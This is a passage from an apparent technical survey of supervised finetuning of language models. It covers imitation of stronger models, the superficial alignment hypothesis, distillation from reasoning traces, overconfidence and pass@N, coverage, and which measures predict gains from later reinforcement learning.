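In one example, a user asks how actor-critic algorithms improve on REINFORCE, an older method of reinforcement learning. ChatGPT and the student both give an overview, a list of differences and a closing summary, but ChatGPT's answer is mostly right and the student's is wrong throughout. A rater needs knowledge of the subject or time to look things up to tell the answers apart, and crowd workers often had neither. Using GPT-4 as the judge did not solve the problem, because its ratings showed the same trends.

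The choice of prompts may also have raised the students' ratings. Gudibande and colleagues left programming out of the human comparison because crowd workers could not judge it reliably, so the ratings missed a skill in which the students had gained nothing. For requests that need no special knowledge, the raters may have been right to score the students highly, since a clear, well-organised answer is much of what the user wants.

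### Whether finetuning teaches only style

In the same month, Zhou and colleagues made a general claim of this kind, the superficial alignment hypothesis, in their paper on LIMA. It holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that finetuning teaches it which formats to use with users. If so, a small set of examples should be enough for finetuning. Crowd workers rated LIMA's answers at least as good as GPT-4's on 43% of 300 prompts. They also tended to prefer LIMA, which was finetuned on 1,000 examples, to a model finetuned from the same base on 52,000.

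This evidence consists mostly of preferences, which had misled people about the ChatGPT imitations. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested the claim on tasks with checkable answers instead. They finetuned Llama and Mistral models on increasing numbers of examples in mathematics, programming, instruction following and questions that require combining several facts. Accuracy P rose with the number of examples D roughly as a power law:

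P ∝ D^(1/b)

where b is a constant fitted to each model and task. Such a law must break down eventually, since accuracy cannot exceed 100%, but the gains continued up to the largest datasets they tried, which had 2,700 to 15,000 examples.

They also used GPT-4o to sort the wrong answers by type of error. Formatting errors almost stopped falling after 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, while reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling with 1,000 examples and again with the full dataset. Raghavendra and colleagues point out that the total number of mistakes closely followed the number of reasoning errors, but that is weak evidence, because a wrong answer to a multi-step problem nearly always contains a reasoning error. It is more informative that formatting errors levelled off earlier than reasoning and arithmetic errors.

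In one comparison, they finetuned Llama-3 8B on either LIMA's 1,000 general examples or 1,000 examples of the task, and used GPT-4o to judge which answers were better.

| Task | Correct, LIMA examples (%) | Correct, task examples (%) | Judge prefers LIMA model (%) | Judge prefers task model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 14.7 | 46.5 | 84.4 | 0.24 |
| Combining several facts | 21 | 36 | 20 | 57 |

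On mathematics, the judge preferred the LIMA model on 84.4% of the problems, although that model was usually wrong. The task model was right and the LIMA model wrong on at least 31.8% of the problems. Even if these included all of the 15.6% on which the judge did not prefer the LIMA model, the judge still chose a wrong answer over a right one on at least 16% of all problems. On the other task, the judge preferred the more accurate model, so its preference for a chatbot's style does not always decide the result.

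In another experiment, Raghavendra and colleagues tested whether finetuning can add knowledge, using questions they wrote about 100 news events from after Llama-3's pretraining cutoff. On questions that needed one further step, finetuning on the events raised the base model's accuracy from 12% to 37%. The accuracy of a model that had first learned multi-step answering rose from 27% to 55%, a similar gain. When the events were put in the prompt instead, the base model reached only 34%, while the other model reached 71%. The earlier finetuning therefore helped the model use facts in the prompt more than it helped the model learn new ones.

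Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, argue that the dispute arose partly because nobody had defined the hypothesis precisely. They measure how much information a model still needs in order to do a task. For a task T and a target score δ, let

C(T, δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T, given the model's weights θ

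The program can contain finetuning examples, a small set of added weights or a prompt. Under the hypothesis, many tasks need a very long program without the model but a short one with it. Nobody can compute the exact minimum length, but the length of any working program is an upper limit. Vergara-Browne and colleagues used open models of 3 to 32 billion parameters and found programs of about 151 kilobytes that gave strong results on some mathematics, translation and instruction-following tasks.

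A model that had only been pretrained needed far longer programs to reach its best scores, typically megabytes to gigabytes. After the developers' finetuning and reinforcement learning, much shorter programs reached the same scores. On this measure, both sides are partly right, because a little information brings out much of what a pretrained model can do, and more examples still add to it. The definition sets no length below which a change counts as superficial, so we can use it to measure how much finetuning adds but not to decide whether that amount counts as style.

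### Learning from worked solutions

The ChatGPT conversations mostly showed finished answers. Since 2025, developers have more often finetuned on reasoning traces, the intermediate steps a model writes before its answer. This has given small models large gains on problems they previously could not solve. For example, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports finetuning open models as small as 1.5 billion parameters on 800,000 samples from the much larger DeepSeek-R1 model. It found that even the smallest student beat models without such reasoning on mathematics.

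In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments on how to build such a dataset. They finetuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1.2 million mathematics, programming and science traces from the reasoning model QwQ-32B. The table shows accuracy in per cent on four tests they did not use when designing the dataset.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 8.0 | 53.3 |
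| HMMT, February 2025 (competition mathematics) | 2.0 | 42.7 |
| LiveCodeBench, June 2024 to January 2025 (programming) | 16.3 | 51.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, multiple choice (expert knowledge) | 12.7 | 10.2 |

The student got better at problems it could work through step by step, but not at an exam that depends heavily on specialist knowledge. This is compatible with the ChatGPT experiments, in which general imitation did not add knowledge but training on the tested task helped.

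More data accounts for only part of the improvement. Three earlier datasets in the same project had 17,000, 114,000 and about a million examples, and the models finetuned on them scored 12.7%, 25.3% and 38.7% on AIME 2025. The final dataset was only a fifth larger than the third, but the model finetuned on it scored 53.3%. Most of that last gain must have come from better questions, a different teacher and other changes to the recipe.

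*The Distillation Game* (2026) compared traces with bare answers. It finetuned Llama-3.2-3B on solutions from three commercial models and averaged the results over three seeds.

| Training data | GSM8K (%) | MATH (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Questions and final answers | 3.4 | 11.3 |
| Traces from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.8 | 12.1 |
| Traces from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.6 | 16.3 |
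| Traces from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.8 | 14.8 |

Nearly all of the gain on GSM8K's school math problems came from the worked steps. On the harder MATH problems, the steps added at most five points to the gain from training on answers alone. The starting scores are so low that the base model was probably failing to write out a solution, so part of the GSM8K gain may come from an ability it already had but did not use. Kopiczko and colleagues suggested the same about their models. For a developer who wants correct answers, it matters more that the student now solves new problems.

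### When more traces make the student worse

Finetuning on worked solutions can also seriously damage a model. *SFT or RL?* (Chen, Tu and colleagues, 2025) finetuned models that take both images and text. Their teacher, DeepSeek-R1, could not process images, so GPT-4o first described each one. DeepSeek-R1 reasoned from the description, GPT-3.5 removed phrases such as references to a caption, and another model kept only the solutions with correct answers.

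The student, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, averaged 31.8% on six tests of visual mathematics before finetuning. Its average fell to 21.6% after finetuning on 25,000 examples and to 12.7% after 126,000. Finetuning it instead on a separate set of 55,000 traces that contained apparent self-correction, such as "wait", lowered the average to 21.3%. Across four models, those with 7 billion parameters lost about as large a share of their original scores as those with 2 or 3 billion.

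Chen and colleagues conclude that the students copied the look of reasoning, with long and hesitant steps, without learning to reason. However, their comparison of dataset sizes varied more than the number of examples. For the smaller set, they chose the 25,000 examples with the highest perplexity under two small Qwen models, believing that harder examples teach more. The full set therefore added easier examples, and training on it for the same number of epochs took about five times as many updates. Adding these examples made the student worse, but the results do not show that quantity alone was the cause.

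Part of the harm may come from how the team made the data. DeepSeek-R1 reasoned from a written description, while the student has to find the relevant details in the picture. By imitating these traces, the student learns to state such details fluently, whether or not it has identified them correctly. Chen and colleagues did not test this explanation.

The students had also already been through instruction training, so finetuning could do them more harm than it could do a base model. Chen and colleagues found that the instruction-trained Qwen2-VL-7B scored 12.7 points lower when it was finetuned before reinforcement learning than with reinforcement learning alone. For the base version of the same model, the difference was 5.0 points.

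### Separating the solution from the teacher's manner

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?*, met a similar problem in text. Their student, Qwen3-8B, was already a good reasoning model, and finetuning it on solutions from the stronger GPT-OSS-120B made it worse at programming. They suspected that the student was spending its training on the teacher's manner. Qwen3-8B tends to open with "Okay, let's see", for instance, and GPT-OSS-120B with "We need to". They split the loss into two sums over tokens:

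L = L_capability + L_style

Likelihood gains on tokens that carry the solution, such as code and numbers, should help with the task, while gains on tokens that set the tone or connect the steps should not.

Their method, TESSY, leaves the loss as it is and changes the data. The two models write each trace together:

1. The student writes up to 20 tokens, starting with its usual opening.
2. A small classifier finds the first token that belongs to the solution and deletes everything from there on.
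3. The teacher continues from that point, and a second classifier cuts its text at the first token of style.
4. The models alternate in this way until the reasoning is complete, and the student writes the final answer.

To train the classifiers, Huang and colleagues had the teacher mark the style passages in 100,000 pieces of reasoning from each model. The teacher wrote up to 78% of the tokens in the finished traces. The researchers finetuned Qwen3-8B on 80,000 examples of each kind of data for up to nine epochs. The table shows percentage accuracy on three programming tests and one mathematics test.

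| Training data | LiveCodeBench v6 | LiveCodeBench-Pro | OJBench | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6 | 25.4 | 18.8 | 69.2 |
| Teacher's traces | 36.6 | 22.1 | 8.7 | 66.5 |
| Student's traces, written with the teacher's answer in view | 43.4 | 19.3 | 14.2 | 62.3 |
| TESSY | 55.4 | 36.7 | 25.4 | 70.1 |

With the same questions and the same teacher, training on the combined traces improved the student on all three programming tests, while training on the teacher's own traces made it worse on all three. A familiar style is not enough to improve the student, since training on traces it wrote itself also made it worse (third row).

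Results with other teachers support the style explanation. TESSY's advantage over the teacher's own traces was 16.8 points with GPT-OSS-120B and 3.5 with DeepSeek-R1, but only 1.1 with a larger Qwen3 model, whose style is presumably closest to the student's. *TraceForge* (Wang, 2026) reports a gain on programming from rewriting a teacher's reasoning in the style of the student's model family, but it used a single run per dataset, and its baseline varied widely during training.

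Length may account for some of the advantage. GPT-OSS-120B tends to reason for longer than the student, and the student's contributions seem to have led it to finish sooner. When Huang and colleagues tested the paired models directly on OJBench, the pair scored 11 points higher than the teacher alone with a limit of 40,000 tokens, but the teacher scored slightly higher with a limit of 64,000. The finetuned students also had a limit of 40,000 tokens, so those that learned the teacher's longer traces may have reached it more often. Finetuning on shortened traces in the teacher's own style would help separate the two explanations.

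The line between style and solution is also uncertain. Huang and colleagues count words such as "wait" and "but" as style, yet they cite evidence that these words help a model reason. If they do help, this style may be part of the ability to reason, and TESSY may work partly because it preserves the student's own way of checking its steps.

Imitation can do less damage to a student with less prior training. When Huang and colleagues started from the base version of Qwen3-8B, both the teacher's traces and TESSY's improved it, though its scores stayed well below those of the finished Qwen3-8B. This helps reconcile the failures with the success of Guha and colleagues, whose student had instruction training but scored only 8% on AIME 2025. The finished Qwen3-8B started at 69%, so a typical trace could teach it little and could easily disrupt behavior that already worked.

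### What kind of data transfers ability

Imitation is most likely to transfer ability when the examples show the steps for solving the task itself, those steps are mostly sound, and the student model can follow them but can't yet produce them reliably.

The worked steps in the training data have to be consistent as well as detailed. *Procedure without Judgment* (2026) describes teaching a small model a procedure whose result a program can check exactly. The student got the exact result in 53% of cases after training on 148 traces from frontier models, and in 92% after training on 2,000 traces from an algorithm. Of that 39-point gain, 23 points came from increasing the number of algorithm traces from 148 to 2,000, and about 16 came from changing the teacher. An algorithm carries out the steps the same way each time, which probably makes the procedure easier to infer from few examples.

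The evidence at first seems to conflict on whether the solutions used for finetuning need to be correct. Guha and colleagues tried many ways of filtering out wrong answers, and none brought a significant gain. But Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, found that errors greatly reduced accuracy. They finetuned a one-billion-parameter model on GSM8K solutions and counted a problem as solved if either of two attempts was right. The model solved 43.6% of problems when finetuned on correct solutions. When they corrupted every example but kept the layout of the solutions, the average fell to 13.8%.

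The two studies introduced very different errors. Misra and colleagues put a mistake into the working, the final answer or both, and usually carried it through the later steps. Some of their datasets paired correct working with a wrong answer, so the average does not measure the effect of bad steps alone. A strong teacher's failed attempt at a hard problem may still contain many valid steps that the student can learn from. Removing these attempts also removes some of the hardest questions.

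A teacher's own score is a poor guide to how useful it will be for a given student. In experiments by Guha and colleagues, QwQ-32B was a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1 despite scoring lower on the target benchmarks. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) proposes testing whether a trace suits the student by showing the student the first part of a correct trace, letting it continue several times and recording how often it reaches the right answer. If the student fails even after seeing most of the solution, the trace is probably too hard to follow, and training on it may teach little beyond the teacher's style. If the student succeeds from the first line, it has little left to learn from that trace. The useful examples should lie between these extremes, and a developer can look for them before starting a full training run.

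## Mathematical reasoning: confidence, repeated sampling and later reinforcement learning

Because a program can check the answers to many mathematics problems, developers can sample many answers from a finetuned model and keep one that passes the check, or train the model further by rewarding correct answers. Both methods work only if the model gives the right answer at least occasionally. A model that now assigns very high probability to a wrong answer may never produce the right one, even if finetuning has made its first answers right more often overall.

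### How loss combines correctness with confidence

Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, separate correctness from confidence with a simplified model. It answers yes-or-no questions, gets a share a of them right, and always gives its chosen answer the same probability c. The correct answer therefore has probability c when the model is right and 1 − c when it is wrong, and the average loss is

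L = −a ln c − (1 − a) ln(1 − c)

The table applies this formula to two invented models.

| | Confident model | Cautious model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (a) | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Confidence (c) | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| Loss from right answers (nats) | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| Loss from wrong answers (nats) | 0.46 | 0.28 |
| Total loss (nats) | 0.47 | 0.42 |

The confident model is right more often but has the higher loss, because its loss on each error is 4.6 nats, compared with 1.9 for the cautious model. For a given accuracy, the loss is lowest when confidence equals accuracy. At a confidence of 0.99, a model needs an accuracy of 91.0% to match the cautious model's loss, and at 0.999 it needs 93.9%.

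A less accurate model can also have a lower loss than a more accurate one that is underconfident. For example, a model with 90% accuracy and a confidence of 0.6 has a loss of 0.55, while a model with 77% accuracy and a confidence of 0.8 has a loss of 0.54.

Both rankings are wrong for a user who takes one answer, but the first is right for a user who can sample several answers and check them. On a question that the confident model usually gets wrong, each sample has a 1% chance of being correct, compared with 15% for the cautious model. After ten samples per question, the confident model has found the right answer to 91% of the questions and the cautious model to 97%. Ten samples are unnecessary for a yes-or-no question, but the same reasoning applies to problems with many possible answers.

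A real model's confidence varies, so Veličković and colleagues also compared checkpoints of a small model trained on parity, the task of deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. They trained on strings of up to 16 bits and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps. On new strings of the same lengths, checkpoints with lower loss were usually more accurate, with a correlation of −0.94 between loss and accuracy. On strings of 128 bits the correlation was positive, and the most accurate checkpoint had one of the worst losses. That checkpoint was also among the most confident, so its errors added heavily to its loss. Loss on examples like the training data is therefore much safer for choosing a checkpoint than loss on longer or harder problems.

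### Wrong sequences with almost no loss

Veličković and colleagues also prove that a confident model must get some long sequences wrong at almost no cost in perplexity. Their theorem concerns a decoder-only transformer, the standard design for language models, that has to copy a string of bits. It makes four assumptions:

- The model's position embeddings, which encode the place of each token, are compact. Most embeddings in common use meet this mathematical condition.
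- The model uses greedy decoding.
- Its probabilities have a floor, so no single token can have infinite loss.
- There is an infinite string of which the model correctly copies every initial stretch, giving each correct bit a probability of at least 1 − γ, where γ is below one half.

Then, for any ε > 0 and any sufficiently large N, there is a string of N bits that the model copies wrongly with a loss per token below −ln(1 − γ) + ε. If the model copies the original string with certainty, γ is zero, so the loss on the wrongly copied strings approaches zero as they get longer.

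The proof uses an earlier result that changing one token in a long enough input hardly changes such a model's output probabilities. Suppose a model reliably copies strings of zeros. If the last of 10,000 zeros becomes a one, the model still writes 10,000 zeros and gets one bit wrong. Even if it gave the correct bit a probability of one in a million, the error would add 13.8 nats to the total log loss and only 0.0014 nats to the average per token.

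Veličković and colleagues found this pattern in a small transformer trained to copy and in Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google. The Gemma results were noisier, partly because the model sometimes predicted an early end to its answer.

The theorem guarantees at least one such string at each large length, but it doesn't show that such strings are common. The effect comes mostly from averaging, since the total loss on the string would still include the 13.8 nats. Averaging has the same effect on a long worked solution with one wrong digit.

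### More epochs, fewer problems solved

Researchers measure repeated sampling by pass@N, the share of problems for which at least one of N sampled answers is correct. This score is relevant when a program, such as a proof checker or a set of software tests, can pick out the correct answer. Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, found that longer finetuning can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@N. They finetuned the base version of Llama-3-8B on 12,000 problems from MATH and tested it on 500 others. The training examples gave the final answers without working. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved.

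| Epochs | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@256 | Pass@4k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4 | 30.0 | 65.2 | 82.5 |
| 2 | 5.3 | 31.4 | 64.5 | 80.0 |
| 3 | 6.5 | 28.7 | 54.5 | 79.2 |
| 4 | 7.4 | 22.9 | 44.5 | 63.0 |

The model kept improving when given one attempt per problem, but the share of problems it never solved in about 4,000 attempts rose from 17.5% to 37%. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model showed the same pattern.

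If a sampled answer to a single problem is correct with probability p, then pass@N is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which rises whenever p does. Across two problems, however, one model can have a higher pass@1 than another but a lower pass@N. In an example from Chen, Raventós and colleagues, one model assigns probability 1 to the right answer to the first problem and to a wrong answer to the second, so it scores 50% regardless of the number of attempts. Another model gives the right answer to each problem with probability 0.1, so it scores only 10% with one attempt, but 52% with seven and over 99% with fifty.

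The best level of confidence therefore depends on the number of attempts. Suppose that problems of a certain kind have two plausible answers, of which the first is right 60% of the time and the second 40%. If the model gives the first answer with probability q, then

pass@N = 0.6 × [1 − (1 − q)^N] + 0.4 × [1 − q^N]

The best choice of q is 1 for one attempt, 0.6 for two and about 0.51 for ten. Chen, Raventós and colleagues prove bounds for the general case, where the best confidence in the top answer also falls as the number of attempts, N, grows.

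The value of q that maximises the expected log-likelihood in this example is also 0.6, so log-likelihood itself does not favour overconfidence. The overconfidence comes from repeatedly fitting a limited set of answers. Each training problem has one reference answer, and the model can keep lowering its training loss by moving more probability to that answer. Chen, Raventós and colleagues found that the probability the model gave to its own greedy answers on the test problems rose with every epoch, and that by the end only a small fraction of the highly confident answers were right. By the formula of Veličković and colleagues, confident errors like these also raise the loss on held-out problems, so validation loss might have signalled the fall in pass@N even while pass@1 was improving.

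Easy training problems contributed most to the overconfidence. Early in the first epoch, training on problems of any difficulty would have improved pass@256 on the test problems, but near the end of that epoch, further training on the easiest problems would have lowered it.

This is an extreme case because the training examples had no worked steps. Many MATH answers are small whole numbers, so a model that spreads its probability over plausible numbers will get some right by luck in 4,000 attempts. Part of the drop in pass@4k is therefore probably due to fewer lucky guesses rather than weaker mathematical ability.

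### A loss for repeated sampling

Chen, Raventós and colleagues propose a loss that matches the number of attempts the user plans to make. If p is the probability of the whole reference answer, the new loss is

−ln[1 − (1 − p)^N]

This is the negative logarithm of the chance that N samples include the reference answer. With N = 1 it is the ordinary loss. For larger N, each training update is the ordinary update multiplied by

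F = N (1 − p)^(N−1) p / [1 − (1 − p)^N]

With N = 256, F falls from 0.99 at p = 0.0001 to 0.58 at p = 1/256 and 0.03 at p = 0.02, so an answer has almost no effect on training once its probability is well above 1/N.

Models trained with this loss were less confident, and they solved more problems when the N in the loss was close to the number of attempts in the test. Models trained for many attempts did worse than the standard model when given only a few attempts.

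The model can reach the same answer through many different worked solutions, so the method estimates the answer's probability by sampling. The table compares the standard loss with the new one for N = 64.

| Epochs | Pass@1, standard (%) | Pass@1, new (%) | Pass@64, standard (%) | Pass@64, new (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3 | 5.0 | 51.2 | 55.3 |
| 3 | 9.0 | 8.3 | 61.7 | 63.1 |
| 5 | 9.9 | 7.8 | 60.9 | 64.3 |

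With worked steps, the standard model's pass@64 hardly fell, and its answers were less overconfident than without them. Most developers now finetune reasoning models on worked solutions, so this table better shows how large a problem they face.

Guessing does not help with formal proofs, because a proof checker must accept every step. Chen, Raventós and colleagues finetuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to write such proofs and applied their loss at each step. With about 4,000 attempts at each problem in MiniF2F, a set of formal competition problems, the standard model proved 37.4% of the problems. Four models with different settings of the new loss proved between 37.0% and 39.5%. Together, the five models proved 43.6%, while the standard model proved 39.5% with the same total number of attempts. Most of the gain therefore came from combining models that search in different ways.

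### Coverage

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, describe the property of a model's probabilities that governs repeated sampling. They call it the coverage profile and define it as

Cov_N = the probability that p_data(y | x) / p_model(y | x) ≥ N

where the prompt x and the response y come from the data distribution. Despite the name, a low value is good. Cov_N is the share of responses to which the model gives no more than 1/N of their probability in the data.

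Taking logarithms shows how coverage relates to likelihood. The condition becomes

ln p_data(y | x) − ln p_model(y | x) ≥ ln N

Maximum likelihood minimises the average of the left-hand side over the data, which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The coverage profile measures how often the left-hand side is large, so it describes the upper tail of its distribution.

One model can have a better mean than another but a worse tail. Suppose the first model's log-probability for every response is 4 nats below the data's. It gives each response about 1/55 of its probability under the data, so its divergence is 4 nats and its Cov₁₀₀ is zero. A second model matches the data on 90% of responses and is 20 nats below it on the rest. Its divergence is only 2 nats, but its Cov₁₀₀ is 10%, and a hundred samples will almost never include any of the responses it underestimates.

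The same reasoning explains why best-of-N sampling depends on coverage. In this method, a program draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. If the model gives a good answer at least 1/N of the probability that answer has in the data, a number of samples proportional to N will probably include it. Chen, Huang and colleagues prove that good coverage is both necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling to succeed in general. The data must also contain good answers. If only a tenth of the responses in the data are correct, the guarantee allows ten times as many failures.

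A low divergence does guarantee some coverage, since

Cov_N ≤ KL / (ln N − 1)

but this is often too weak to be useful. If a model falls short by just 0.01 nats per token on solutions of 1,000 tokens, the divergence is 10 nats. For N = 1,000 the bound is then about 1.7, which is no information at all, because a share can never exceed 1.

Chen, Huang and colleagues tested the idea by training models to reason about graphs (networks of points and links). Because they built the task, they knew the true probabilities and could calculate both the divergence and the coverage. The divergence fell throughout training, while coverage could get worse again. The two measures predicted pass@N about equally well for small N, but coverage predicted it better for large N. When they made the sequences longer, the final divergence grew in proportion to length, while the final coverage stayed the same.

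### Why maximum likelihood tends to give good coverage

The main result of Chen, Huang and colleagues supports maximising likelihood. They prove that the model with the highest likelihood on the training data tends to have good coverage, even when its divergence is large or infinite.

One of their examples has only two possible responses, one of which has a probability of 1 in 1,000. A dataset of 500 examples will lack this rare response about 61% of the time. When it does, maximum likelihood gives the response a probability of zero, and the divergence is infinite. But Cov_N is only 0.1%, because the response the model fails to cover occurs once in a thousand times.

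The general argument relies on the logarithm. When the model gives a training example less than 1/N of its true probability, its log-likelihood falls by at least ln N compared with that of the true distribution. A model that did this on many examples could not have the highest likelihood, because the true distribution would beat it. Since each such failure costs more as N grows, coverage can improve faster for large N. The resulting bound has the form

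Cov_N ≲ (1 / ln N) × (fine complexity / n) + (coarse complexity / n)

where n is the number of examples and the two complexities count how many meaningfully different models the developer could have fitted, at a fine and a coarse scale. The length of the responses doesn't appear explicitly.

This is consistent with the results on MATH. The theorem assumes that some available model matches the data distribution exactly, and it is not very informative when the model is flexible enough to memorise its examples, as a large language model can with 12,000 short answers. It also applies to the best-fitting model rather than the one that training finds. In a simplified linear setting, Chen, Huang and colleagues show that a single pass of ordinary gradient descent can produce a model whose coverage worsens with length. Limiting the size of each update removes this dependence on length.

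They also propose a way to choose between checkpoints. The true probabilities of real text are unknown, so each checkpoint takes a turn as the reference in a tournament. For each pair of checkpoints A and B, the developer measures the share of held-out examples to which B gives at least N times A's probability. A's score is the highest such share against any rival, and the checkpoint with the lowest score wins. Suppose B gives at least 64 times A's probability to 8 of 100 held-out solutions, while A gives at least 64 times B's probability to only one. The tournament for N = 64 picks B, even if A has the lower average loss.

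In the graph experiment, this rule picked better checkpoints for pass@N than choosing the one with the lowest divergence did. It needs only the probabilities of existing solutions, so it takes far less compute than sampling thousands of answers. But it cannot detect a solution that every checkpoint covers equally badly, and the evidence so far comes from proofs and an artificial task.

### What predicts results after reinforcement learning

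In reinforcement learning for mathematics, a model attempts problems and training raises the probability of the attempts that reach a correct answer. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, describe what this can do when there is also a penalty of strength β for moving away from the starting model. The ideal result is

p_new(y | x) ∝ p_start(y | x) × e^(R/β)

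where R is the reward. With a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 22,000. An answer that the model first gave 1% of the time ends up at 99.6%. One that it gave once in a billion attempts reaches only about 1 in 45,000.

In practice, the model would never sample that second answer in training, so it could not learn from it. The usual method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples a group of answers to each problem. It updates the model only on problems where some answers in the group are right and others wrong, as *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) points out. A finetuned model with a high pass@N therefore has more problems to learn from.

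In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) tested which measures taken after finetuning predict accuracy after GRPO. They trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters, using more than a million GPU hours. In one set of experiments, they varied the number of examples and epochs, drawing all examples from one source. In the other, they fixed the training settings and varied how they selected examples, such as taking the shortest or longest. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks.

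| Prediction from | Llama3-8B, amount and epochs | Mistral-NeMo-12B, amount and epochs | Llama3-8B, choice of examples | Mistral-NeMo-12B, choice of examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Loss on held-out solutions | 0.94 | 0.90 | – | – |
| Pass@64 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

Held-out loss ranked the models about as well as pass@64 and clearly better than pass@1, the score developers most often try to maximise. It also predicted the final scores themselves well. For Mistral, predictions from loss explained 79% of the variance in final accuracy, compared with 57% for pass@64 and 29% for pass@1, though the standard errors for loss and pass@64 were around 30 percentage points.

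Kang and colleagues could not use loss to compare different selections of examples. Each selection had its own validation set, and short, uniform solutions are easier to predict whatever the model has learned. A common validation set might help, but models trained on the data most like it would still have an advantage. Pass@64 avoids this difficulty but takes much more computation, since the researchers sampled 256 answers to each question to estimate it.

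Pass@1 after finetuning was a poor guide to accuracy after reinforcement learning when models had trained for many epochs or on the shortest solutions. Mistral's accuracy after finetuning kept rising up to four epochs, but its accuracy after reinforcement learning stopped improving after two. Before reinforcement learning, models finetuned for eight epochs were better than those finetuned for two, but afterward they were visibly worse. Training on the shortest solutions raised pass@1 quickly but led to smaller gains from reinforcement learning. Some repetition helped, since two epochs on half the examples usually beat one epoch on all of them, both before and after reinforcement learning.

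In these runs, validation loss rose as pass@1 improved, as in several studies of assistants and long worked solutions. The rise predicted that the model would gain less from the next stage of training, so it mattered only to a developer who planned to continue after finetuning.

Finetuning isn't always good preparation for reinforcement learning. In one study, finetuning substantially raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B, but accuracy after reinforcement learning got worse the longer the model had been finetuned on the same examples. The study covers only mathematics and one reinforcement-learning method.

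In their experiments with deliberately corrupted solutions, Misra and colleagues also found that accuracy after finetuning was a poor guide to accuracy after GRPO, with no statistically significant correlation between the two. Yet every kind of finetuning they tried was better than none. Their small model reached 35.0% with reinforcement learning alone, and 69.3% when it was first finetuned on 8 corrupted examples that taught only the layout of a solution. A little finetuning can therefore help a lot if it makes the model write answers that the reward program can recognise.

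Loss on the finetuning data can also show that a model has trained too little. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) started reinforcement learning from four checkpoints of one finetuning run. Results after reinforcement learning improved sharply once the finetuning loss had fallen to about 0.16, although accuracy before reinforcement learning had risen only moderately. The results after reinforcement learning peaked at a finetuning loss of about 0.05.

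### Changing the log-likelihood objective

Developers can also change the finetuning objective. The −p objective of Li and colleagues favours tokens to which the model already assigns fairly high probability, and should help most with a single attempt. The loss for repeated sampling instead reduces the weight of likely answers, and should be most useful when the model can make many attempts.

Both −p and the standard loss belong to a family that Li and colleagues define as

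f(p) = (1 − p^α) / α

As α approaches zero, this loss becomes −ln p. At α = 1 it is 1 − p, which has the same effect on training as −p. In mathematics, accuracy rose with α up to about 1 and then stayed level. On the unfamiliar puzzles where the standard loss did better, the best α was 0.1, the lowest value tested, and accuracy fell quickly as α approached 1.

A simpler change worked about as well in mathematics. Li and colleagues kept the standard loss but left out every token with a probability below 0.2. Qwen2.5-Math-7B then averaged 38.2% on five benchmarks, compared with 36.5% for the −p loss and 22.7% for the standard loss on all tokens, so the least probable tokens seem to cause most of the harm. Some may be errors, and others may be arbitrary wording choices that a capable model gains nothing from copying.

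Li and colleagues suggest choosing the objective based on the average probability that the base model gives the training tokens. That average was 0.81 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics, about 0.5 for models on medical questions and about 0.01 on the puzzles. On the medical questions, the two objectives gave similar results.

Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*, describe these losses by the probabilities that each one trains the model to match. At every token, the target is

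Q = γ × (the observed token) + (1 − γ) × (a distribution over alternatives)

Standard finetuning sets γ to 1, so the target is entirely the observed token. Weighting each token's loss by its probability p, which amounts to the −p objective, sets γ to p and fills the rest of the target with the model's current predictions. The model learns nothing from its own predictions, so it learns little from an unlikely token, which is a drawback when that token is new knowledge rather than noise.

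Their own method, Target-SFT, also sets γ to p but fills the rest with a blend of the model's and a teacher's predictions. The teacher is usually the instruction-trained version of the same model. The table gives average accuracy in per cent. NuminaMath and OpenR1 are sets of worked mathematics solutions. Distillation means training on a fixed mixture of the teacher's predictions and the observed tokens.

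| Model and training data | Before | Standard | Weighted by p | Distillation | Target-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, NuminaMath | 14.9 | 16.7 | 32.9 | 30.8 | 38.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, NuminaMath | 15.8 | 23.9 | 37.3 | 25.8 | 39.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, OpenR1 | 15.8 | 40.6 | 32.2 | 47.4 | 49.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, medicine | 22.6 | 47.4 | 38.6 | 41.9 | 47.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, medicine | 48.5 | 40.4 | 47.4 | 50.2 | 52.7 |

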